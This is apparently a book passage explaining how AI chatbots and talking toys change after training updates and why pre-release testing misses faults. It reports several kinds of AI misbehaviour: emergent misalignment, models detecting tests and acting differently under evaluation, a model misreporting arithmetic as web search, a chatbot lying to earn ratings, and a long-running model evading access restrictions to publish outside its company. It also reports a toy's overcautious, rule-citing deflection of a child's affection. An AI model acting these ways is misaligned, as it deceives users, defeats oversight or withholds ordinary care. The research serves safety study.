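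Developers can also use feedback to predict how users will react to a version before its release. Meta's heart-predicting model scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using the model to hold back versions that users would like less, but only alongside checks of safety, accuracy and helpfulness, because on its own it mostly measures a positive tone.

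*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommendation system, argues that training on users' real reactions is safer than training on a reward model's predictions, because a system can exploit errors in the predictions, whereas reactions directly reflect what users prefer. In its live trials, training on real reactions increased watch time by 0.61 per cent, compared with 0.54 per cent for the reward model. Using real reactions removes one source of error, but the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment also gave their ratings directly, and the chatbot got good ratings by lying about a booking.

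Users' reactions are safer to use for detecting faults than as a training reward. If engineers read the conversations behind a cluster of bad ratings, they can find the fault and decide what to change, whereas training on the same ratings changes the model in whatever way raises the score. Monitoring reactions still misses some faults, because people seldom complain about an answer that flatters them. It misses more with talking toys, because a three-year-old has no thumbs-down button and the easiest reaction for the maker to record is how long the child kept talking.

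## How small changes to a model or its instructions spread

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released its GPT-5.1 model, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. A safety researcher at the company had also noticed a few uses of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in its answers and asked colleagues to count them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

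The company took the matter more seriously a few months later, when GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often. Its engineers traced them to an optional personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt instructed the model to be playful and to acknowledge that the world is strange. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often there as in other responses. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company checked, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style had tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them.

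That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. Yet creature words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion as with them. OpenAI thinks the problem then got worse because its engineers fine-tune models partly on earlier versions' answers, some of which mentioned goblins. The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy setting, and it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added a line to the instructions for Codex, its programming tool, to keep the creatures out.

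### Why training on one thing changes another

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change made for one prompt affects others. In a very simple model, each prompt is a list of numbers x, and the score for mentioning a goblin is w·x, which means multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. To make a goblin more likely after one Nerdy prompt, x₁, training adds a small multiple of that prompt to the weights:

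w ← w + ηx₁

The score for any other prompt x₂ then rises by η(x₁·x₂). If we picture the prompts as arrows of equal length, this is the first prompt's rise multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. Two requests for help with a spreadsheet, one with the Nerdy instructions and one without, might have a cosine of 0.9, so 90 per cent of the change would carry over. Only a prompt at right angles to the first would be unaffected. The calculation is messier in a real model with many layers, but training on one prompt still affects another more when the two use the weights in similar ways.

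Researchers look inside a model for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something, such as sarcasm or the French language. A model can store more features than it has artificial neurons, but only if the features overlap. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that activating one feature therefore slightly activates others. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) cites reports that amplifying or muting a single feature had unintended effects on others.

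The effects of a new line in the system prompt can spread in a similar way without any training, because the line changes the internal activity that the model uses to compute each reply. It can strengthen a feature such as playfulness in every conversation, which also affects any other behaviour that depends on that feature.

### From insecure code to bad advice about everything

Goblins are harmless, but harmful behaviour can spread in a similar way. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in *Nature*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers whose code had security holes. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers that expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Answers that go against what the developer wants from the model are called misaligned, and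 the spread of such answers from a narrow task to unrelated questions is called emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which summarizes their work, reports that neither produced the effect, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Since insecure code did not cause the change when the user had requested it for teaching, the cause was probably something about giving it to a person who had not asked for it.

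The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original misalignment rate of 20 per cent came from eight questions chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Other researchers soon produced the effect without training on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers in any field, but not after training on the correct ones. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Subtly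 wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and a person checking the data is more likely to miss them.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general the original result was. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. They scored the models' completions of 240 neutral sentences, with 10 meaning a fully aligned answer. The table shows how many points lower the average score was after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

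| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (possibly chance) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (possibly chance) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (possibly chance) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

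Only the first two models showed the effect in both runs. The effect appeared late in training. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code but was still no more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least nine-tenths of the new skill.

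Insecure code appears to be a weak trigger, so this result doesn't show that the small models toy makers tend to use are safe. Wang and colleagues mention work by Edward Turner and others, who used bad medical, financial and sports advice and got misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time from models with as few as 14 billion parameters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suggest why the type of training data matters. When they rewrote data in a different format, for example turning questions and answers about health into programming tasks with the same content, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5 per cent on average. Advice resembles the test questions more closely than code does. A toy company would fine-tune its model on conversations, which also resemble the way the toy will later be used.

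It is less clear how easily the damage can be undone. Wang and colleagues further trained their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and it then gave almost no misaligned answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an even faster recovery in a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned risky financial advice, but noticed that the safe answers in their training data were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They tested only one model, but their result is a reason to check for such differences before trusting a quick repair.

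### Measuring a shift in personality

Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens one unpleasant character, which makes thousands of errors more likely at once, rather than teaching the model each error separately. That character also has opinions on other subjects, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

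They looked for such characters by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest responded to speech by morally dubious characters, and several others to sarcasm. Amplifying the strongest feature, which they named the toxic persona, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same in four open models and pushed misalignment as high as 62 per cent with a single feature. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and kept finding stories about villains.

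Runjin Chen and colleagues had a simpler way to measure a trait, which they described in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They started from a description of the trait, ran the model with instructions to show it and with instructions to avoid it, and averaged the internal activity in each case:

persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The vector can be used to measure how flattering a model's answers are. Suppose answers without flattery average 0 along it and very flattering ones average 10. If a model's ordinary answers average 2 before an update and 5 after it, the update has moved the model towards flattery, even if testers have not yet noticed any. Chen and colleagues made such vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented facts), and *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how the vectors could predict and control the changes that narrow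 fine-tuning caused. Subtracting part of a vector while the model runs can also suppress a trait that training has introduced, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

Internal measurements can give early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad data into good data, the toxic persona became noticeably more active at 5 per cent bad data, although the model's answers still showed no misalignment.

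Li and colleagues dispute the idea that the model takes on a new character. They argue that a new character should make its behaviour worse more or less everywhere. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the original model's internal activity, and found that closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers after training (the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73). Models that were only instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern. The researchers also found that no single misalignment direction fit all their models. When they took the direction found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse.

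Researchers have used the goblins as a harmless behaviour for studying how far training spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to say "goblin", flatter users, cheat on programming tests or reason briefly. They trained each behaviour under 15 different system prompts, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. They defined narrowness as the rate of a behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others. Behaviours stayed narrower when the training prompt had put the model in a state further from its default assistant character. The correlation between this distance and narrowness was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. When models learned to say "goblin" under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the behaviour spread widely to other prompts.

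Earlier training also affected how far the behaviour spread. After the researchers had first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, the habit spread almost everywhere when they later trained it under other prompts, and narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 percentage points. If a company fine-tunes its model again with each product, the effects of the same kind of training could therefore spread further than they did the first time.

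Some of this spread follows a regular curve. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often five models showed a trained trait on the training topic and on other topics, and often finds this relationship:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. If a were −1 and b were 1, a trait that appeared in 50 per cent of answers on the training topic would appear in 16 per cent elsewhere, and one that appeared in 84 per cent would appear in 50 per cent. Most of the spread to other topics would then happen in the last part of training. A company has to measure a and b for its own model and trait before it can use the curve.

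People are poor at predicting the side effects of training data by reading it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training material but cause models trained on them to behave in ways such as recommending self-harm. In a test on a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers were asked to identify a behaviour the data would cause. They were right in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, while an advanced language model was right in 86 per cent.

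### Grok's sixteen hours

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames. (Curio's toy rocket Grok is unrelated.) Some of the Nazi references were unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI blamed an update that took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. It stayed active for 16 hours, so until about three the next afternoon. In the statement quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, the company said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, and that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to X users' existing posts, including extremist ones. The code had brought old instructions back into use. Among those xAI listed were instructions to reflect the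 tone of the post Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct.

Those instructions could plausibly have had this effect because Grok replies in public threads, and the thread becomes part of its context. If a thread is hateful and the instructions ask for a matching tone, Grok is likely to write a hateful reply. Bing's chatbot had copied its users' tone even without such an instruction.

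Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also edited Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. xAI could separate these causes by running the same threads with each change alone, but outsiders cannot, and a company has some reason to blame forgotten code rather than a line it had just written. The forgotten code and the new line both changed Grok's instructions, not its weights, so the episode is good evidence that a few sentences can alter a released product badly within hours. It is weaker evidence that small changes spread in surprising ways, because an instruction about giving offence is much more closely related to offensive posts than car maintenance is to bank robbery.

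### What a maker can see

A toy or device maker may face changes of three sizes, and it can see less of what happened when the change is larger.

| Change | What it alters | What the maker can observe |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the system prompt | The model's activity in every reply, but no weights | The exact wording, if the maker wrote it, and answers with and without the line |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all weights | The data and saved copies, if the maker did the training; otherwise only answers |
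| A replaced model | Everything the old model had learned | Perhaps a new version name, and answers |

A line in the prompt is the easiest change to investigate, because the maker can remove it and ask the same questions again. Its effects can still be large. When Zhao and colleagues instructed a small model to accept harmful requests, the share it accepted rose from 0 to 76.1 per cent. They also fine-tuned the model until it accepted all the harmful requests, then added an instruction to refuse, and it still accepted 26.2 per cent. A line like the one OpenAI added to Codex can reduce a habit but may not eliminate it.

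*SafeTune* (2026) points out that damage from fine-tuning is in the fine-tuned copy, not the model its supplier released, so whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to find and repair it. A maker that trains an open model on its own computers can keep copies from each stage, stop early and apply persona vectors. A maker that uses a supplier's training service can usually see only the finished model's answers. Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they made each training step smaller, using a learning rate 0.03 times as high. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding skill.

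A supplier may replace a model without telling its customers. A persona vector describes activity in one model, so the product maker needs a new vector if the new model has a different internal layout. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the maker cannot measure that activity and can only compare the models' answers. Even a careful comparison can mislead if it reduces the results to one number. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes models with similar overall misalignment rates whose behaviour had changed in very different ways.

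### Do ordinary updates behave like the experiments?

The main doubt about emergent misalignment is that no sensible company would train a product only on 6,000 wrong answers. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became misaligned only when bad data reached around 25 per cent of the training set for health advice and 75 per cent for code. When they fine-tuned it on harmless text written by people, misaligned answers appeared only once the model had also become slightly incoherent.

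Training on useful tasks seems to change a model's character slowly. *Objective Matters* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics. The model's scores on traits such as manipulativeness mostly stayed within the range of chance until it had trained on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. But that is only 2,000 to 4,000 examples of 200 tokens each, and a toy company could easily use more.

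Harmless data can do other kinds of damage much sooner. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safeguards. Such a model refuses fewer dangerous requests, though it has not become malicious and might still answer ordinary questions pleasantly. In an experiment described in *Position* (2026), training on unusual aesthetic preferences led to misaligned answers 5.88 per cent of the time, about as often as training on some deliberately harmful datasets.

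There are also cases from released products. Ye and colleagues report that, after releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest. The data had looked like ordinary training material. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was another case. These cases confirm that ordinary training can have unexpected side effects, although none of them made a model malicious. They don't show how often this happens, because companies rarely publish the updates that went well, and Ye and colleagues' thousands of datasets came from a search designed to find bad ones.

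If a talking bear is fine-tuned on the toy company's own bedtime stories, it is more likely to refuse slightly less often when a child asks about matches, or to put a dragon into every answer about homework, than to start saying it wants to rule the world.

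## Why testing before sale misses these behaviours

A talking toy bear can misbehave in children's homes even if the company held 3,000 test conversations with it before launch and found nothing wrong. A fault may be too rare to turn up in 3,000 conversations, or it may depend on something that children do and testers don't. The testers may also have heard the bear misbehave without counting it as a fault. The bear may behave differently after testing, either because its language model responds to signs of a test or because the company has since changed the bear.

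### What a clean test rules out

Suppose every conversation has the same probability p of containing a fault, and the conversations are independent. The chance that all n test conversations are clean is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a clean test would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5 per cent, so the largest fault rate that remains plausible is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so:

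p ≈ 3/n

If testers find no faults in n independent conversations, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true fault rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. An AI toy bear that gets through 3,000 test conversations without a fault could therefore still have a fault rate as high as 0.1 per cent. At that rate, if families hold 100,000 conversations with the bear each day, about 100 of them will go wrong.

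| Clean test conversations | Highest plausible fault rate | Bad conversations a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

At ten minutes each, the 300,000 conversations in the last row would take one tester nearly 30 years of full-time work. Families would have that many conversations in three days.

The true rate may be well below the upper bound, but even a bear with a fault rate of 0.02 per cent would produce 20 bad conversations a day, and it would pass the 3,000-conversation test more often than not. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If ten testers each work through the same script 300 times, they learn much less than they would from 3,000 different conversations.

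Common faults are far easier to measure than rare ones. If 1 per cent of conversations go wrong, a test of 10,000 will usually include between 80 and 120 bad ones. A maker can therefore estimate the rate of common faults quite precisely before sale.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures can still provide information about a model's risk of failing. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, a question it refused once might get a harmful answer if somebody asked it 10,000 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a particular question produces the unwanted behaviour. Two questions that the model refused can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the highest ones show how close the model came to failing.

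The researchers start with a test set of, for example, 1,000 questions and measure each question's elicitation probability p, either by calculating it from the model's word probabilities or by asking the question many times. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep only the ten highest scores. They plot these scores against the logarithm of the average number of questions one would have to ask to find one that risky. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use for floods, suggests that the points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line forecasts the scores of the riskiest questions in a much larger set.

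On such a line, the exponent in a probability such as 10⁻⁶ shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In this invented example it shrinks by a third:

| Number of questions | Chance that the riskiest one draws a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

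A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see no bad answer. But the trend indicates that 100,000 users' questions would probably include one that gets a bad answer about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested questions that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast how risky the riskiest question would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000.

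A factor of ten is a wide margin, but some forecasts were off by much more. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake here because they falsely reassure a company, and the simpler method underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the method based on the ten highest scores.

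Jones and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a toy maker's problem. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then forecast how strongly the worst prompts would push the model towards answers that favoured seeking power or avoiding being switched off, among other behaviours. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. But the answers were multiple-choice, and the researchers warn that a model may behave differently in open conversation.

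A toy maker can use the method only for a behaviour that somebody has already named, and the same is true of forecasts of abilities from smaller models. The method also assumes that users' questions will be of the same kind as the test questions, and the researchers did not examine what happens when they differ.

### What families do that testers don't

A product's overall fault rate depends on what people talk about as well as on the product:

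overall rate = sum of (share of conversations on a subject × fault rate on that subject)

Suppose a talking toy bear mishandles 2 per cent of conversations about feelings and 0.1 per cent of all others. If 1 per cent of testers' conversations are about feelings, they will measure an overall rate of about 0.12 per cent. If 20 per cent of children's conversations are about feelings, the rate at home will be 0.48 per cent, four times as high, although the bear is the same. Researchers call this difference between tested and actual situations "distribution shift". A larger test with the same mix of conversations doesn't correct it, because it only estimates the testers' rate more precisely.

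For *Off Script* (2023), Michaelis, Cagiltay and colleagues recruited 16 families with a child aged 10 to 12 for a four-week trial of a reading robot called Misty outside the laboratory. The child would read a science book aloud and, every two or three pages, hold up a printed tag that prompted Misty to make a comment the researchers had written in advance. They had designed the activity for one child and one robot. They analysed interviews and 160 videos of reading sessions from six of the families.

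The sessions often involved more people than the design allowed for, and the robot, Misty, had no way of including them. In one session, both parents and two siblings gathered round, then the siblings drifted off to their toys and the family cat ran through the room. In another home, Misty asked whether a girl wanted to carry on reading, and her mother called out "Yes" from elsewhere in the house. Parents bargained over reading goals, corrected pronunciation and laughed at the robot's remarks, while younger siblings asked what the buttons did.

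Children also replied to Misty's comments in ways that nobody had planned for. When Misty said that its neighbours had once been robbed, a girl tried to work out what a robbery would mean to a robot, and suggested that somebody had taken their charging station. Misty told another child that she might become a naturalist like Steve Irwin, the Australian television presenter. She answered that she hoped she wouldn't be stabbed to death by a stingray, as Irwin was.

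The study cannot show how common such moments are, because Michaelis and colleagues picked these six families partly because they went off script more than the others and kept using the robot for the whole month. Misty's lines were fixed, so most of the surprises came from the people. A robot with a language model would have replied to the girl's theory about charging stations, and she would have responded to that reply, so the conversation could have gone much further from anything in a test.

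Researchers at the University of Cambridge studied younger children with a toy of this second kind. Jenny Gibson and Emily Goodacre published the project's first report, AI in the Early Years, on 13 March 2026, according to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026). The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* explains that they filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, which also makes the plush rocket Grok. They then interviewed each child together with a parent, using drawing to help the child and parent talk.

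When a five-year-old said "I love you" to the toy Gabbo, it reminded her to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard it as "you're sad", according to the design magazine Dezeen. It replied that it was a happy little bot and changed the subject. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it could not open it. Gabbo also mistook parents' voices for the child's and sometimes did not respond to interruptions, and several children became visibly frustrated with it.

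Murray and colleagues' adult testers asked Curio's Grok about sex, drugs and violence, and found fairly strong safeguards. The children in London expressed affection and sadness to Gabbo and played make-believe with it, which exposed different weaknesses. Grok and Gabbo are different products, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the adults' line of questioning would not have led them to test pretend play, such as offering the toy an imaginary present.

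Fourteen children are too few to measure how often a toy fails. The researchers kept the study small so that they could watch the play closely, and they concentrated on areas with high levels of disadvantage, so the results may not apply to all families. But a small test with the right users can easily find a common fault. If something goes wrong for one child in five, researchers watching 14 children have a 96 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the fault occurs only when someone says "I love you" to the toy, a test of 3,000 conversations with adults who never say it will miss the fault.

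### Faults that nobody scored

All of Gabbo's replies would pass a test for sexual, violent or dangerous content. Its reply to "I love you" may have come from a safeguard working as intended. Gibson told Dezeen that it looked like overcompensation. She suggested that the toy could instead say how sweet that was, explain that it was only a toy and a bot without feelings like the child's, and offer a hug. She said this reply would also need to be tested with families.

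Scoring children's reactions doesn't fully solve the problem, because a reaction can mislead. The robot Misty once told a girl that she was more than capable of the multiplication and division in her book. The girl replied that it was not going to happen and that she was "not that smart". A tester would probably have marked Misty's comment as a failure. In interviews, though, the girl called such comments encouraging, and at the end of the month she said she would miss the robot's optimism most.

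Large companies have the same difficulty. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o partly because none of them scored sycophancy. In GPT-5.1, the company found a behaviour it calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do arithmetic but presented this as a search. A user would have seen a sensible answer and apparent evidence of research. The behaviour was new with that model, so no list of known faults included it.

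A test can also be too blunt to detect changes in a model's behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, examined a standard test called Challenging Prompts, which the company builds from users' messages that drew bad answers in the past. Four successive GPT-5 models all had a perfect score of zero for extremist content. In actual use, the rate of such content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, and then rose to 4.6. These rates are tiny and rest on few cases, but the test showed none of this variation.

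Testers can look for faults they haven't identified in advance, but this takes more data than counting a known fault. Williams and colleagues used software to search large samples of conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that the software would need at least ten examples to notice a pattern, and allowed for up to ten new kinds of fault. They calculated that about 700,000 samples would let them rule out new faults more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. For a single fault that a tester would recognise from one example, the rule of three gives a limit of about 1 in 233,000 from the same sample.

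### When conditions change after the test

A language model can behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether complete conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the conversations from conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4 per cent of those from real use. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

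A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before its answers. In tests of whether the model would scheme or cheat, it explicitly mentioned an evaluation in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases, and in real use it did so in 0.018 per cent. Broader reasoning about oversight, such as what an examiner might want, appeared in 62 to 76 per cent of these tests and 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

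OpenAI writes on its research blog that current models' awareness of evaluations has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. In an earlier project, the company trained its o3 model to take fewer covert actions, and the rate in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that the trained model might also have become better at recognising tests, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

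These results come from powerful models in tests for programmers and researchers, and nobody has shown that a talking toy changes its behaviour when it is tested. But an adult reading out a list of questions about knives and pills is easy to tell apart from a child playing for an afternoon. If a toy's model did answer the list more cautiously than it would answer a child, the test would make the toy look safer than it is.

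Tests can also be shorter than the use that follows. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes faults in a model that the company built to work on its own for very long periods. The model was not a consumer product. A limited number of OpenAI staff had monitored access to it when it began to do things that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. In one case, it got round restrictions on its access to outside systems and published its results, although its instructions allowed it to post them only inside the company. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions.

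Testing missed these behaviours partly because the model was persistent. A model that works for hours can try many more approaches than one that stops at the first obstacle, and a series of steps can lead to an unacceptable result even if each step looks harmless by itself. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and later restored limited use with closer monitoring. OpenAI did not say what share of the sessions went wrong, so its account shows that a large company's tests can miss such faults but not how often they do.

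A toy lacks this model's abilities, but its maker can also make the mistake of testing too briefly. If a toy's safeguards weaken after half an hour, a ten-minute test will not show it.

The product may also change after testing. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour while a single GPT-5 model was in use. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it, although the largest changes came with new models. The company had also adjusted its system prompts and other settings during this time, and users' habits may have changed, so it is unclear which of these was responsible. Whatever the cause, a measurement from launch week can be out of date a month later, even if the model keeps its name.

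Likewise, if the bear's maker replaces its language model, the count of clean conversations starts again from zero.

### Replaying real conversations

The best answer so far to several of these problems is to build the test from real use. Williams and colleagues took people's conversations with one version of ChatGPT, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the next version write the reply. Another model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used how often each kind appeared in these replies to forecast how often it would appear after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four models between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only users who had allowed this use of their data, and identifying details were removed.

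OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate of a behaviour is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7 in 100,000. GPT-5.2 also labelled replayed conversations as evaluations about as often as it did genuine ones, at 5.1 and 5.4 per cent respectively.

Here are five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, all in cases per 100,000 replies:

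| Kind of content | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The replay predicted GPT-5.4's rates of hate, violent wrongdoing and extremism more accurately than assuming it would behave like GPT-5.2, but it was less accurate for harassment and self-harm. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, though no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Its advantage appeared when behaviour changed, as it was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

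Over three releases, the replay also correctly showed whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its frequency changed by that much, compared with seven for Challenging Prompts. The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results, so they were blind but not strictly predictions. It studied the other releases in hindsight.

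The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in the rate of calculator hacking. The replay suggested 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have reproduced the known rates, so any gap had to come from the replay system and not from a change in what users asked. The replay system caused most of the large errors, and without those the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they ran the model through somewhat different software from what ChatGPT's users were getting, and say they have since corrected this.

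Replays can also help find behaviours that no existing measure covers. When the researchers went back to GPT-5.1, their automated search of replayed conversations found calculator hacking, so it could have found the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, the fault was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it.

OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a toy has 100,000 conversations a day and sends 50 messages in each, a fault at exactly that rate would occur 25 times a day. A serious failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of one million conversations. OpenAI still uses adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures, for such cases.

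Products that act on the world also need a simulated world for testing, because a replay that let an untested model run real commands could cause the damage it was meant to predict. For a set of 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had a second language model invent the computer's responses. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. After the simulator was given the original session, the code and examples of real responses, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The maker of a home assistant could try something similar with simulated lights and locks.

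Most toy companies don't have a million stored conversations, and outside testers have none. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers held with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 of these, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 64 per cent of comparisons, the WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models would do better, which is somewhat better than chance. They would probably do worse for a toy bear, since people seldom use a general chatbot for the kind of pretend play that children have with toys.

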